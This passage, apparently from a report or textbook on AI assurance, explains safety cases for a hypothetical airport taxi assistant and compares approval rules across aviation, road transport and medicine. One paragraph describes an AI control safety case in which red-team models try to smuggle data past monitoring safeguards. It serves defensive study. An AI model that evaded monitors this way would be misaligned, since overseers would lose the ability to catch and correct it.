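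This sampling has to include people the software cleared. A clinician who reads every image may notice disease the software missed, but when the software works alone, nobody learns of a missed case until the patient loses vision or someone checks a sample of the photographs.

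## Writing the safety case

The applicant now has detector tests, simulator sessions, staged encounters, a hazard analysis and a list of operating limits. Different teams produced them for different purposes, and on their own they don't show that the taxi assistant is safe. The safety case joins them into one argument that an assessor can follow and dispute. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

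### The parts and a way to draw them

A safety case makes a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "pilots correct at least 30% of the assistant's misses". The context specifies what the claim covers, such as which pilots and airports. The evidence is a result that someone can check, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is a statement that the applicant relies on without supporting it.

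Much of the reasoning in a safety case comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s used the word "warrant" for the reason that links data to a claim. If 36 of 90 pilots brake in time in a simulator, the claim that a similar share will do so in service needs the warrant that pilots behave the same way in both settings. The people who ran the trial can easily leave this warrant out because it seems obvious to them.

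Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to diagram safety arguments, in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering group.

| GSN element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims add up to a larger one |
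| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Scope or definitions |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement without support |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author chose a claim or strategy |

Solid arrows lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows lead to its context. A claim may not support itself, either directly or through other claims. An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, so a careless one near the top can undermine everything below it. A neat diagram can still contain a bad argument, because the notation only records the argument.

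Hawkins recommends keeping the core of the case short by limiting the risk argument to what directly prevents a hazard. Reasons to trust a piece of evidence, such as the competence of the people who produced it, go into separate confidence arguments. Anything that must stay true in service goes into operational arguments. Marked links connect these arguments to the claims they support, so the reader doesn't have to search for the safety argument among pages about document control.

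### Methods for autonomous systems

UL 4600, a standard that the US body UL first published in 2020, covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists hazards, faults and design questions that the case has to address or rule out with reasons, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. The operator can take a bad reading as a sign that the claim may be false. UL 4600 suits version C of the taxi assistant better than version B, because it was never meant for a product whose safety depends on an attentive driver.

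AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method York researchers published in 2021, covers only the machine-learning component. Engineers work through six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage yields evidence and has a GSN template to put it in. EASA's learning assurance calls for much of the same evidence. AMLAS takes the component's safety requirements from the analysis of the wider system, so an applicant can't use it to decide whether missing 1% of obstacles is good enough.

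Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), a companion method from 2022, covers that wider system. Its eight stages address the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept for operating safely, requirements, design, failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. For the taxi assistant, an applicant could use AMLAS for the obstacle detector and SACE for exits from the operational design domain (ODD) and for the fallback. Neither includes a way to measure how often a supervisor corrects the system's errors.

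### Version B: a case that rests on the pilot

Suppose the authority and the applicant have agreed that the team in version B may fail to stop for at most 0.8% of obstacles. Part of the safety case might read as follows (the results are invented).

- G1, claim: The pilot and assistant together fail to stop for at most 0.8% of obstacles.
  - Context: version B, in daylight, at named airports, within the listed limits on weather, speed, staffing and time on task.
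  - Assumption: airline staff load current airport maps.
  - Strategy: add the obstacles that neither the assistant nor the pilot stops for to those where the pilot cancels correct braking.
    - G2, claim: The assistant misses at most 1% of obstacles. Evidence: learning assurance records and staged encounters.
    - G3, claim: Pilots notice and correct at least 30% of those misses in time.
      - G3.1, claim: The pilot has at least three seconds to react. Evidence: braking calculation and track tests.
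      - G3.2, claim: Pilots who are used to the assistant brake in time when it misses an obstacle without warning. Evidence: a simulator trial in which 36 of 90 pilots did so.
      - G3.3, claim: Crews keep to the limits on staffing and time on task. Evidence: timer records and audits.
    - G4, claim: Pilots cancel correct braking at most once in 1,000 times. Evidence: routine simulator sessions.

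The sum is 1% × 70% + 0.1% = 0.8%. In the trial, 36 of the 90 pilots (40%) succeeded, but this supports a claim of only 30% because the lower 95% confidence limit is about 31%. G4 needs about 3,000 correct brakings without a cancellation. These are easier to collect than planted misses because the pilots don't have to be surprised.

G3 is the main branch, and only the trial could show that it is true. Fault trees, which engineers already use to trace how hardware failures combine into an accident, would probably not support it well. Lanzi and colleagues consider them unsuitable for analysing human performance because they deal poorly with dependencies and with events that unfold over time.

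Hawkins gives a worked example of a claim that depends on users, in a safety case for an insulin pump. One challenge to the case is that people may not use the pump as the guide describes. He answers it with an operational argument that someone has defined correct use, that users have had training, and that independent auditors check how people use the pump. The audit reports can't exist until the pumps are in use, so the developer writes that branch of the argument early and adds the reports later. G3.3 works the same way. But training records and audits only show that a crew followed the procedure, and a pilot can follow it perfectly and still fail to notice a tow bar.

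### Version C: the same case without the pilot

Nobody monitors version C, so G3 and G4 no longer apply. Suppose the applicant claims that version C poses no more risk to people near the aircraft than version A, in which the team misses 0.3% of obstacles.

- G1, claim: Version C exposes people near the aircraft to no more risk than version A.
  - Context: the same airports and weather, with one supervisor for a stated number of aircraft.
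  - Strategy: argue over missed obstacles, exits from the ODD, stops and waiting aircraft.
    - G2, claim: The assistant misses at most 1% of obstacles. Evidence: as in version B.
    - G5, claim: The backup radar stops the aircraft for at least 80% of those misses. Evidence: both systems run on the same obstacles.
    - G6, claim: The aircraft detects exits from the ODD and its own faults. Evidence: monitor tests and deliberately caused faults.
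    - G7, claim: After an exit or fault, the aircraft reaches a safe place without help. Evidence: design rules and fallback tests.
    - G8, claim: Supervisors handle alerts safely and in time, even when all the aircraft stop at once. Evidence: timed simulator sessions and a surge test.

G2 and G5 add up to 0.2%. The remaining 0.1 percentage points have to cover other kinds of harm, such as an aircraft stopping on a runway, which the applicant must convert into comparable terms. With the 70% radar from the earlier calculation, obstacles alone would use up the whole allowance.

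| Evidence | Use in version B | Use in version C |
|---|---|---|
| Detector tests and learning assurance | Supports G2 | Carries over if the cameras, airports and speeds are the same |
| Braking calculation | Shows that the pilot has time to react | Gives the stopping distance only |
| Trial of 90 pilots | Supports G3 | Loses its force |
| Crew timer records and audits | Supports G3 | Loses its force; supervisors need their own |
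| ODD monitor tests | Shows that the pilot gets a timely warning | Supports G6, but G7 needs new tests |

The pilot trial doesn't show that a remote supervisor would catch the software's misses, even though the pilots and the supervisor are all trained people overseeing the same software. The pilots caught misses by looking out of the window, while the supervisor sees nothing until an alert arrives.

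### How an assessor attacks the case

Hawkins distinguishes rebuttals, which offer evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting challenges, which leave open whether the claim is true but show that the evidence doesn't support it. Assessors seldom have the data for a rebuttal, so most of their useful challenges are undercutting ones.

The link between a claim and the smaller claims supporting it often depends on unstated assumptions. To find them, the assessor can ask what else would have to be true for the smaller claims to be enough. In version B, multiplying G2 by G3 assumes that the misses planted in the simulator resemble the real ones. The calculation also treats the limits in G2, G3 and G4 as certain. If each holds with 95% confidence, all three hold together with only 85% confidence in the worst case. In *HUCAN*, a later paper on certifying air traffic automation, Lanzi, Spiller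 and colleagues recommend first describing the whole arrangement of people and machines and writing down its assumptions. They then list what can vary, including people's reaction times and differences in how they interpret information, and build critical scenarios from the list. Their toolbox reserves simulations with real operators for fairly mature designs, so an assumption about people may go untested for much of a project.

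Evidence gathered under conditions other than those in the claim is easier to spot, because every trial has a date, a place and a list of participants to compare with the claim's context. Pilots who tested the assistant last spring, for example, may also have used an older version of the software.

The assessor can search for every place that cites the pilot trial to find credit for the pilot that the applicant has counted in both severity and probability. A less obvious form of this error is to count the pilot's attention more than once. The applicant may claim that the pilot watches for obstacles, notices dusk, and checks each new clearance. Each claim may be true when a trial tests it separately, but one pilot may not be able to do all three at once.

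Safeguards may also depend on one another in ways nobody has tested. The most obvious example in version C is that the detector and the radar may fail on the same obstacle. G6 and G8 are linked less obviously. When fog arrives, a monitor that works perfectly stops all the aircraft within minutes and overwhelms the supervisor with alerts. The applicant could therefore pass a separate test of each claim but fail a test of both in the same fog.

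### A flaw found and repaired

An assessor compares the detector's test report with the pilot trial report in the version B case. The test report shows that half of the detector's misses come from low sun on wet ground, although only 5% of movements take place in those conditions. The trial report shows that every session took place in clear daylight. The case therefore measures pilots' performance only in conditions where the detector rarely misses.

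This challenge undercuts G3, and the applicant responds by repeating the trial in low sun, where pilots correct only 10% of the misses. The detector misses 10 obstacles per million movements, five in ordinary conditions and five in low sun. Pilots catch two of the five in ordinary conditions and an average of 0.5 of the five in low sun, or 25% overall. This is below the 30% claimed in G3, so the new trial rebuts G3. The team fails to stop for 0.75% of obstacles, or 0.85% when cancelled braking is included, so G1 is false.

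Hawkins lists five ways to respond to a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or monitor for the problem. Here the applicant has to change the system or the argument. More training might help, but the applicant would have to show that with a third trial. The simplest change is to switch the assistant off in low sun on wet ground, where the team misses 4.5 of the 50 obstacles and an unaided pilot would miss about one.

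The context of G1 then excludes low sun on wet ground, and the detector's miss rate in the remaining conditions falls to about 0.53%. With pilots correcting 30% of the misses, and an allowance for cancelled braking, the team fails to stop for about 0.5% of obstacles. The repair also needs a way to tell when the sun is low. Conventional software can calculate the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's heading, and can warn the pilot before a turn into the glare. Wetness is harder to measure, so the applicant may prefer to exclude low sun on any surface. The new limit also requires testing the detector again on new data.

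Hawkins repairs the argument differently in his pump example. The first list of hazards covered low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps then pointed to allergic reactions to the materials, so he adds these to the list and a matching claim to the argument. He also advises recording defeated challenges in a separate view, so that later readers can see why the case was built as it was.

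### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (*Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. It concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

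He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In Toulmin's terms, this was a warrant that nobody had written down or tested. It led people to treat the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed, even though, as Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* relates, earlier incidents should have alerted them. A manufacturer of taxi assistants could easily make a similar assumption because pilots have supervised autopilots safely for decades.

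Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator that Britain set up after his review.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and later papers, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises the safety case method itself for encouraging confirmation bias. The writer sets out to show that a system is safe, and so looks for evidence that supports this conclusion. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write.

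The traditional defence against bias is independent review. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the UK's offshore safety-case rules, answered Leveson in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review with the same title as her paper. He argues that the British and Australian systems guard against bias by having a well-qualified regulator rigorously challenge each case. But in a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson objected that reviewers have the same bias as authors. The Nimrod safety case supports her to some extent, because it had an independent adviser. Reviewers help most when they do something the author hasn't, such as comparing the detector's failures with the conditions of the pilot trial.

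A second defence is to have authors look for flaws in their own argument. Hawkins has developers look for challenges at every level of the argument before they write the next. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby call for a documented search for defeaters, which are doubts that would overturn part of the argument. They also describe a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. Someone writing a countercase for version B would start with the conditions in which the detector fails most often, and would probably identify low sun within an hour. Researchers are still working on how to record and manage such doubts, most recently in *Defeater Cards* (2026).

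Developers of AI agents have gone further by having one team try to break another team's safeguards. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines a case for an AI agent used inside a company, where the safety claim depends on monitoring. A red team builds models that try to smuggle data past the safeguards, in a setting that imitates the real one. This makes it much less tempting to test gently. But the case still needs a claim that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, which is a weak point it shares with G3.

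Measurable indicators don't depend on anyone's willingness to doubt the safety case. If the figure claimed in G3 is 30%, the airline can use 30% as the alarm level for pilots' results in unannounced simulator tests, provided the planted misses resemble the detector's real ones.

There is no strong evidence for any of these replies, or for the safety case as a whole. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety. Most of it is interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to play down its benefits. They add that few safety activities of any kind have better evidence, because serious accidents are rare and nobody can run the same project twice.

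The offshore industry illustrates the difficulty. Leveson wrote that it had suffered much higher accident rates under safety cases. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data don't support her claim. But his data start several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they can't show whether the rules changed accident rates. He also quotes a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that the rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But the review collected perceived benefits, and some companies doubted that these justified the cost.

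Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. Such rules work well for equipment with a long history, but taxi assistants have little. Lanzi and colleagues consider purely prescriptive certification insufficient for machine learning, because nobody can audit a trained model step by step. An authority can combine prescriptive rules with a safety case. Wilkinson points out that British offshore regulation does this, as the Piper Alpha inquiry recommended. For version B, the authority could leave the argument to the applicant but prescribe the test most open to bias, by requiring unannounced misses, experienced pilots and the conditions in which the detector fails most.

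## Approval rules in aviation, road transport and medicine

An authority can prescribe a test or reject a safety case before a product is used only if the law requires its approval first. Aviation and medical regulators in Europe and the United States have this power, as do European road authorities, but the American road authority mostly does not. The most important evidence is expected to shift from evidence about people to evidence about the system once nobody supervises it, and the fields differ in how closely they follow this pattern.

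### Aviation: two scales and a ceiling

EASA, which certifies aircraft designs in the European Union, has no binding rules on machine learning yet. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper is guidance, which EASA can bring into a project through a Certification Review Item, a document for handling a question that existing rules don't cover. An EASA-approved design organisation would also have to apply for a change to its design procedures before applying to certify the product.

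Issue 02 has more than 120 objectives. Which ones an applicant must meet depends on the system's AI level and its assurance level. Some objectives apply from AI Level 1A upwards, some from 1B or 2A, and some only at 2B. The assurance level determines whether each objective is optional, required, or required with independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must check it. EASA treats the two scales as largely separate. Even a Level 1A system, which only supplies information, can be safety-critical.

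The second scale also sets a ceiling. The table lines up three assurance scales as EASA does, with the most critical uses at the top. The item development assurance level (IDAL) applies to a single piece of hardware or software on an aircraft. SWAL applies to air traffic software, and AL is another scale for ground systems.

| On board (IDAL) | Air traffic software (SWAL) | Ground systems (AL) |
|---|---|---|
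| A: not accepted | 1: not accepted | 1: not accepted |
| B: not accepted | no equivalent | 2: not accepted |
| C: supervised learning only | 2: not accepted | 3: not accepted |
| no equivalent | 3: supervised learning only | 4: supervised learning only |
| D: accepted | 4: accepted | 5: accepted |

In supervised learning, engineers train the model on labelled examples. In unsupervised learning the examples have no labels, and EASA considers the methods for bounding errors on new data even less mature than for supervised learning. EASA set the ceiling because operating experience is limited and there is no agreed way to meet the hardest objectives at the top levels. An airborne component may go one row higher than a ground component.

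EASA also forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside an AI component. Normally, when two independent items protect the same function, engineers can develop them less rigorously than the function would otherwise require, because both would have to fail. Under Issue 02, adding the backup radar to the taxi assistant would not allow a lower level for the detector.

Only version A of the assistant looks eligible under the ceiling today, although EASA didn't design the ceiling as a limit on autonomy. On the severities used earlier, hitting a ground worker is a hazardous failure, which normally calls for level B. If the assistant in version A stays silent, the pilot is still taxiing and looking out, so the applicant could argue for level C or D. In version B, the applicant reaches level C only by showing that the pilot would prevent the collision. In the invented trial, pilots braked in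 time for 40% of the misses. An authority that gives a crew action either full credit or none, as the FAA does, would probably give none for version B, and version C has no pilot to credit.

### From guidance to binding rules

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the proposal's general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. According to AVweb, the consultation closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September.

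A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA had promised this proposal for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. Applicants can therefore read the proposed general requirements but do not yet know how they will fit into, for example, the certification rules for large aircraft.

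EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task list the regulations on pilots' licences and medical fitness, air traffic controllers' licences, air traffic services, aerodromes and ground handling among those affected. This breadth makes sense for human-AI teams, because a certificate for version B would assume that pilots have practised with undetected obstacles, and whether they have depends on the rules on pilot training.

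Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends EASA's guidance to the more autonomous systems at Level 3. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA does not appear to have published a final version by early October.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system alerts them, as in version C. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. The backup radar might count as a simple example. The post is a second-hand account, so an applicant would need to check the wording of the paper.

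The post also reports a proposal to relax the ban on lowering assurance levels. If an AI system makes operations safer overall, its assurance level could be lowered by one, though never for catastrophic failures and never below a fixed floor. An EASA board would judge each claim. The reduction would take a hazardous function from level B to level C, so version B might become eligible if the final text keeps the ceiling at C.

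The outcome would depend on the baseline, since version C does better than a pilot without an assistant but worse than a pilot using version A. If EASA adopts the idea, it will have to specify the baseline, or applicants will pick the easier one.

### The FAA and the shared standard

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) contrasts EASA's "standards-first" approach with the FAA's "applications-first" one, which started from individual projects. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed requirements. Under these principles, applicants should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, start with less critical functions, and keep the model fixed after deployment. The FAA also warns against personifying AI and holds designers and developers accountable for what it does. According to the paper,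 the roadmap has no counterpart to EASA's levels of human-AI teaming.

When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper. The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computation with a small neural network. It chose a level D function, whose failure would have little effect and which leaves the decision to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved a means of compliance, which is an agreed way of showing that the function meets the rules.

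That approval settled how Collins could prove its case, but Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that the FAA approved the function itself. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins, so their view of the project as a valuable pathfinder is partly the company's view of its own work. They also list no evidence on how pilots use the recommendation. That is reasonable for altitude advice, but the project offers little help with version B, where the hardest evidence to gather concerns the pilot.

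People involved in American certification disagree about how much has to change. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry speaker named Ford, describing the Collins project, sees no need to reinvent assurance, because engineers can verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assurance cannot rely on traditional aviation design methods. These positions are closer than they sound, because Ford's method depends on testers observing enough of the behaviour. They probably can for a small network that recommends altitudes, but a detector that faces every possible view of a taxiway is much harder to cover.

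The two authorities hope to agree on a shared standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE, a European standards body, calls ED-324. Existing software standards have engineers trace each line of code to a requirement, which they can't do with the learned numbers inside a neural network. The new standard adds a development process for the machine-learning component, while the existing standards still apply to the ordinary software and hardware around it. The first edition covers only IDAL C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

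Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the document in mid-2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

EASA worries that the standard will come too late to support its rulemaking, and wants it to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work rather than on the finished model. It would rather have applicants set requirements for the model itself, including its precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour inside and outside its ODD. The FAA has a point, since a team can follow every step and still train a poor detector. But an applicant could follow the draft's processes and meet every requirement on the FAA's list without learning how often pilots correct the detector's mistakes.

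If the FAA and EASA don't converge, manufacturers will have to prove the same component twice. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the leaders of both agencies will regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation together.

Approvals have come more slowly than officials expected. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA had a framework for certifying a first Level 1 system in 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later mentioned a traffic-detection system that EASA might certify early in 2026. No public report seems to confirm that EASA certified it. The means of compliance for Collins therefore remains the clearest formal step by either authority.

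### Road transport: approval before sale or scrutiny after it

Under type approval, a country accepts the decisions of other national authorities that apply the same UN regulation. The requirements change with the system's autonomy. Regulation No. 171 covers systems that leave the driver responsible, and it requires the car to monitor the driver. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver may look away, and it requires the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't take over. Germany's authority approved the first automated lane keeping system, from Mercedes-Benz, in December 2021.

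The rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 cover automated driving more generally. They come in two forms, one for each of two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement on type approval include the European Union and Japan. A new regulation under that agreement takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of notification, so Regulation No. 185 should come into force around the start of 2027. The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement. A country that votes for a global regulation under that agreement must begin its own process for adopting it, but the process may end without a new national rule.

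The maker's main requirements for approval are a safety management system and a safety case. The safety management system is the set of processes the company uses to find and control risks during design, production and operation, and the authority audits these processes. In the safety case, the maker argues that the particular driving system is safe, and the authority checks those claims against track and road tests. The authority needs to examine both because a company could have excellent processes and a weak product, or the reverse. After the sale, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

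The EU adopted a similar combination for fully automated vehicles in 2022, but initially limited manufacturers to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. That cap serves the same purpose as starting with a narrow operational design domain (ODD).

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The standards include no test of how well an automated system drives or how well a driver supervises it. A company can therefore truthfully certify an ordinary car and sell it with a Level 2 system without submitting any evidence about drivers. If a vehicle lacks equipment that the standards assume, such as a steering wheel, the manufacturer may need an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

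Much of the federal scrutiny comes after vehicles are on the road. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance, and it can seek a recall if it finds a defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update with more warnings. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued. NHTSA got its evidence from crashes, but an authority with power to approve the system beforehand could have asked for a trial with ordinary drivers.

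States fill some of the gap for driverless vehicles. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a public service. Its requirements increase with autonomy, much as in a type-approval system, but they apply only within the state.

Under self-certification, the global rules will be harder to enforce than a brake standard, because NHTSA can't judge a safety case with a spot check. A reviewer has to read the argument, inspect the evidence and look for what is missing. If the United States adopts the global rules without giving NHTSA a reason and the staff to read safety cases, a vehicle could go on sale without anyone outside the manufacturer having reviewed its safety case.

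### Medicine: from better readers to an accurate program

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices, depending on their risk and novelty. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, in which the FDA sets special controls that later devices of that kind must meet. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

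Within these routes, the controls change with the device's autonomy. The regulation for software that helps doctors find suspicious areas on medical images requires the maker to show that the device improves readers' performance, which in practice means a reader study like the mammography study described earlier. The retinal program that the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018 has no reader whose performance could be improved, so its controls require the maker to show the program's own sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use.

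Evidence about people is still needed. The same controls require a training programme for the staff who take the photographs, and a human factors test of whether the training works. The evidence now concerns the people who supply the input rather than those who check the output. Version C of the taxi assistant similarly needs evidence about the airline staff who load the airport maps and the supervisors who restart a stopped aircraft.

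Competing retinal programs later reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process. This means that each maker does not have to argue over which evidence counts, but it also means that the first authorisation influences the later ones. If the original controls had missed a weakness, the FDA could easily have repeated the oversight for every later device.

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, and in its guidance it increasingly asks makers to describe the user as well as the device. In its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software, it asks how much the device automates compared with current practice, who will use it and where it fits in their work. The same month, an international group of medical regulators that includes the FDA published principles for machine learning, which recommend focusing on the performance of the human-AI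 team, where a person is involved, rather than the model alone. The principles aren't binding, but they come closer than anything in road regulation to assessing the team.

US law exempts from FDA review certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on it. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption to be more permissive toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

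This exemption, like EASA's for independently verified tools, depends on people checking the output, which many clinicians in the earlier experiments failed to do. FDA reviewers would have better evidence if they asked for a small test of whether users reject wrong recommendations, at least for software that influences serious decisions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the organisation using the system to carry out, or do both.

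The Article then requires that, as far as is appropriate, overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

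Almost all of this concerns ability, as EASA's suggested test for over-reliance does. Article 14 lists sound conditions for oversight, but an applicant who meets them still has to measure whether oversight works.

The Act applies to products by two routes. An AI system in a medical device is high-risk if the device law requires an independent body to assess the device, and Article 14 then applies to it directly. Cars and aircraft are on a separate list, and the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for them. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation and led to EASA's 2025 proposal. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the second route as well.

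The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the Act and the basic aviation regulation, and the resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The date for regulated products matters less for aircraft and cars, since the requirements reach them through their own sector's rules.

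Level 3B is the hard case because Article 14 calls for oversight by natural persons, and at 3B no end user is involved. EASA tries to reconcile the two through delegated oversight, as described in the blog post. An independent monitor may well be safer than a bored supervisor, as the backup radar was in the earlier calculations, but it isn't a person. EASA has some flexibility because aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, while a device maker under the direct route has less.

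### Whether one framework can serve all fields

The EU has gone furthest towards a common framework, and the case for one is strong. Automation bias affects pilots, drivers and radiologists, and every field needs defined operating conditions and tests of whether people notice errors. Without common terms, each regulator would have to learn the same lessons separately.

The same question arises within aviation. According to the regulatory team at the training company CAE, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA proposes high-level, technology-neutral requirements instead of amending each area's rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. That principle would rule out the retinal program if it applied in every field. EASA offers other aviation authorities common questions and terms, but doesn't claim that even they should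 adopt its model unchanged.

Aviation sets numerical limits on failure probability, but engineers don't normally apply them to software. A general AI law that copied those limits would therefore go beyond aviation practice. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) overstates the precedent when it presents aviation as proof that regulators could set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for AI in general.

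The stronger objection to a single framework is that users' training and the time they have to act differ across the three fields. Airline pilots train on a particular aircraft and face regular checks, while a car buyer may never read the manual. A radiologist can take another minute over a scan, but a pilot in version B may have three seconds. Stopping a system safely also means different things. A car can pull over and a taxiing aircraft can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft on final approach can't. Switching off the retinal program just sends the patient to a specialist.

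A common framework can therefore supply the questions, such as who notices an error, how much time they have and how the applicant knows this, but each field has to set its own tests and pass marks. Article 14 roughly follows this division, and its value for cars and aircraft will depend on how specific the sector rules become.

| Field | Who decides, and when | Main documents | A person supervises | Little or no supervision |
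|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | EASA, before use | Issue 02; the 2025 proposal, not yet binding | Objectives rise from Level 1A to 2B; no IDAL A or B | Proposed Issue 03 only |
| US aviation | FAA, before use | Existing rules and issue papers | Case by case, starting with level D | No general method yet |
| Roads under UN type approval | National authority, before sale | Regulations No. 171, 157 and 185 | The car monitors the driver | Audit of safety management, safety case, tests, reporting |
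| US roads | Maker certifies; NHTSA acts mostly after sale | Federal standards, crash reports, state permits | No federal test of drivers' supervision | No federal test of driving ability; some states require permits |
| US medical devices | FDA, before sale | 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval | For image-reading aids, proof that readers improve | For the retinal program, its own accuracy and a test of staff training |
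| EU AI Act | Device assessors directly; aviation and vehicle authorities through their own rules | Article 14 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must match autonomy; unclear at Level 3B |

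## Moving from supervised use to greater autonomy

An airline that has used version B for a year without a collision will ask whether it still needs the pilot. The year's record is evidence, but it covers a pilot and an assistant working together, and the case for version C has to rest on evidence about the assistant, its backup and its fallback.

### What 200,000 supervised movements can measure

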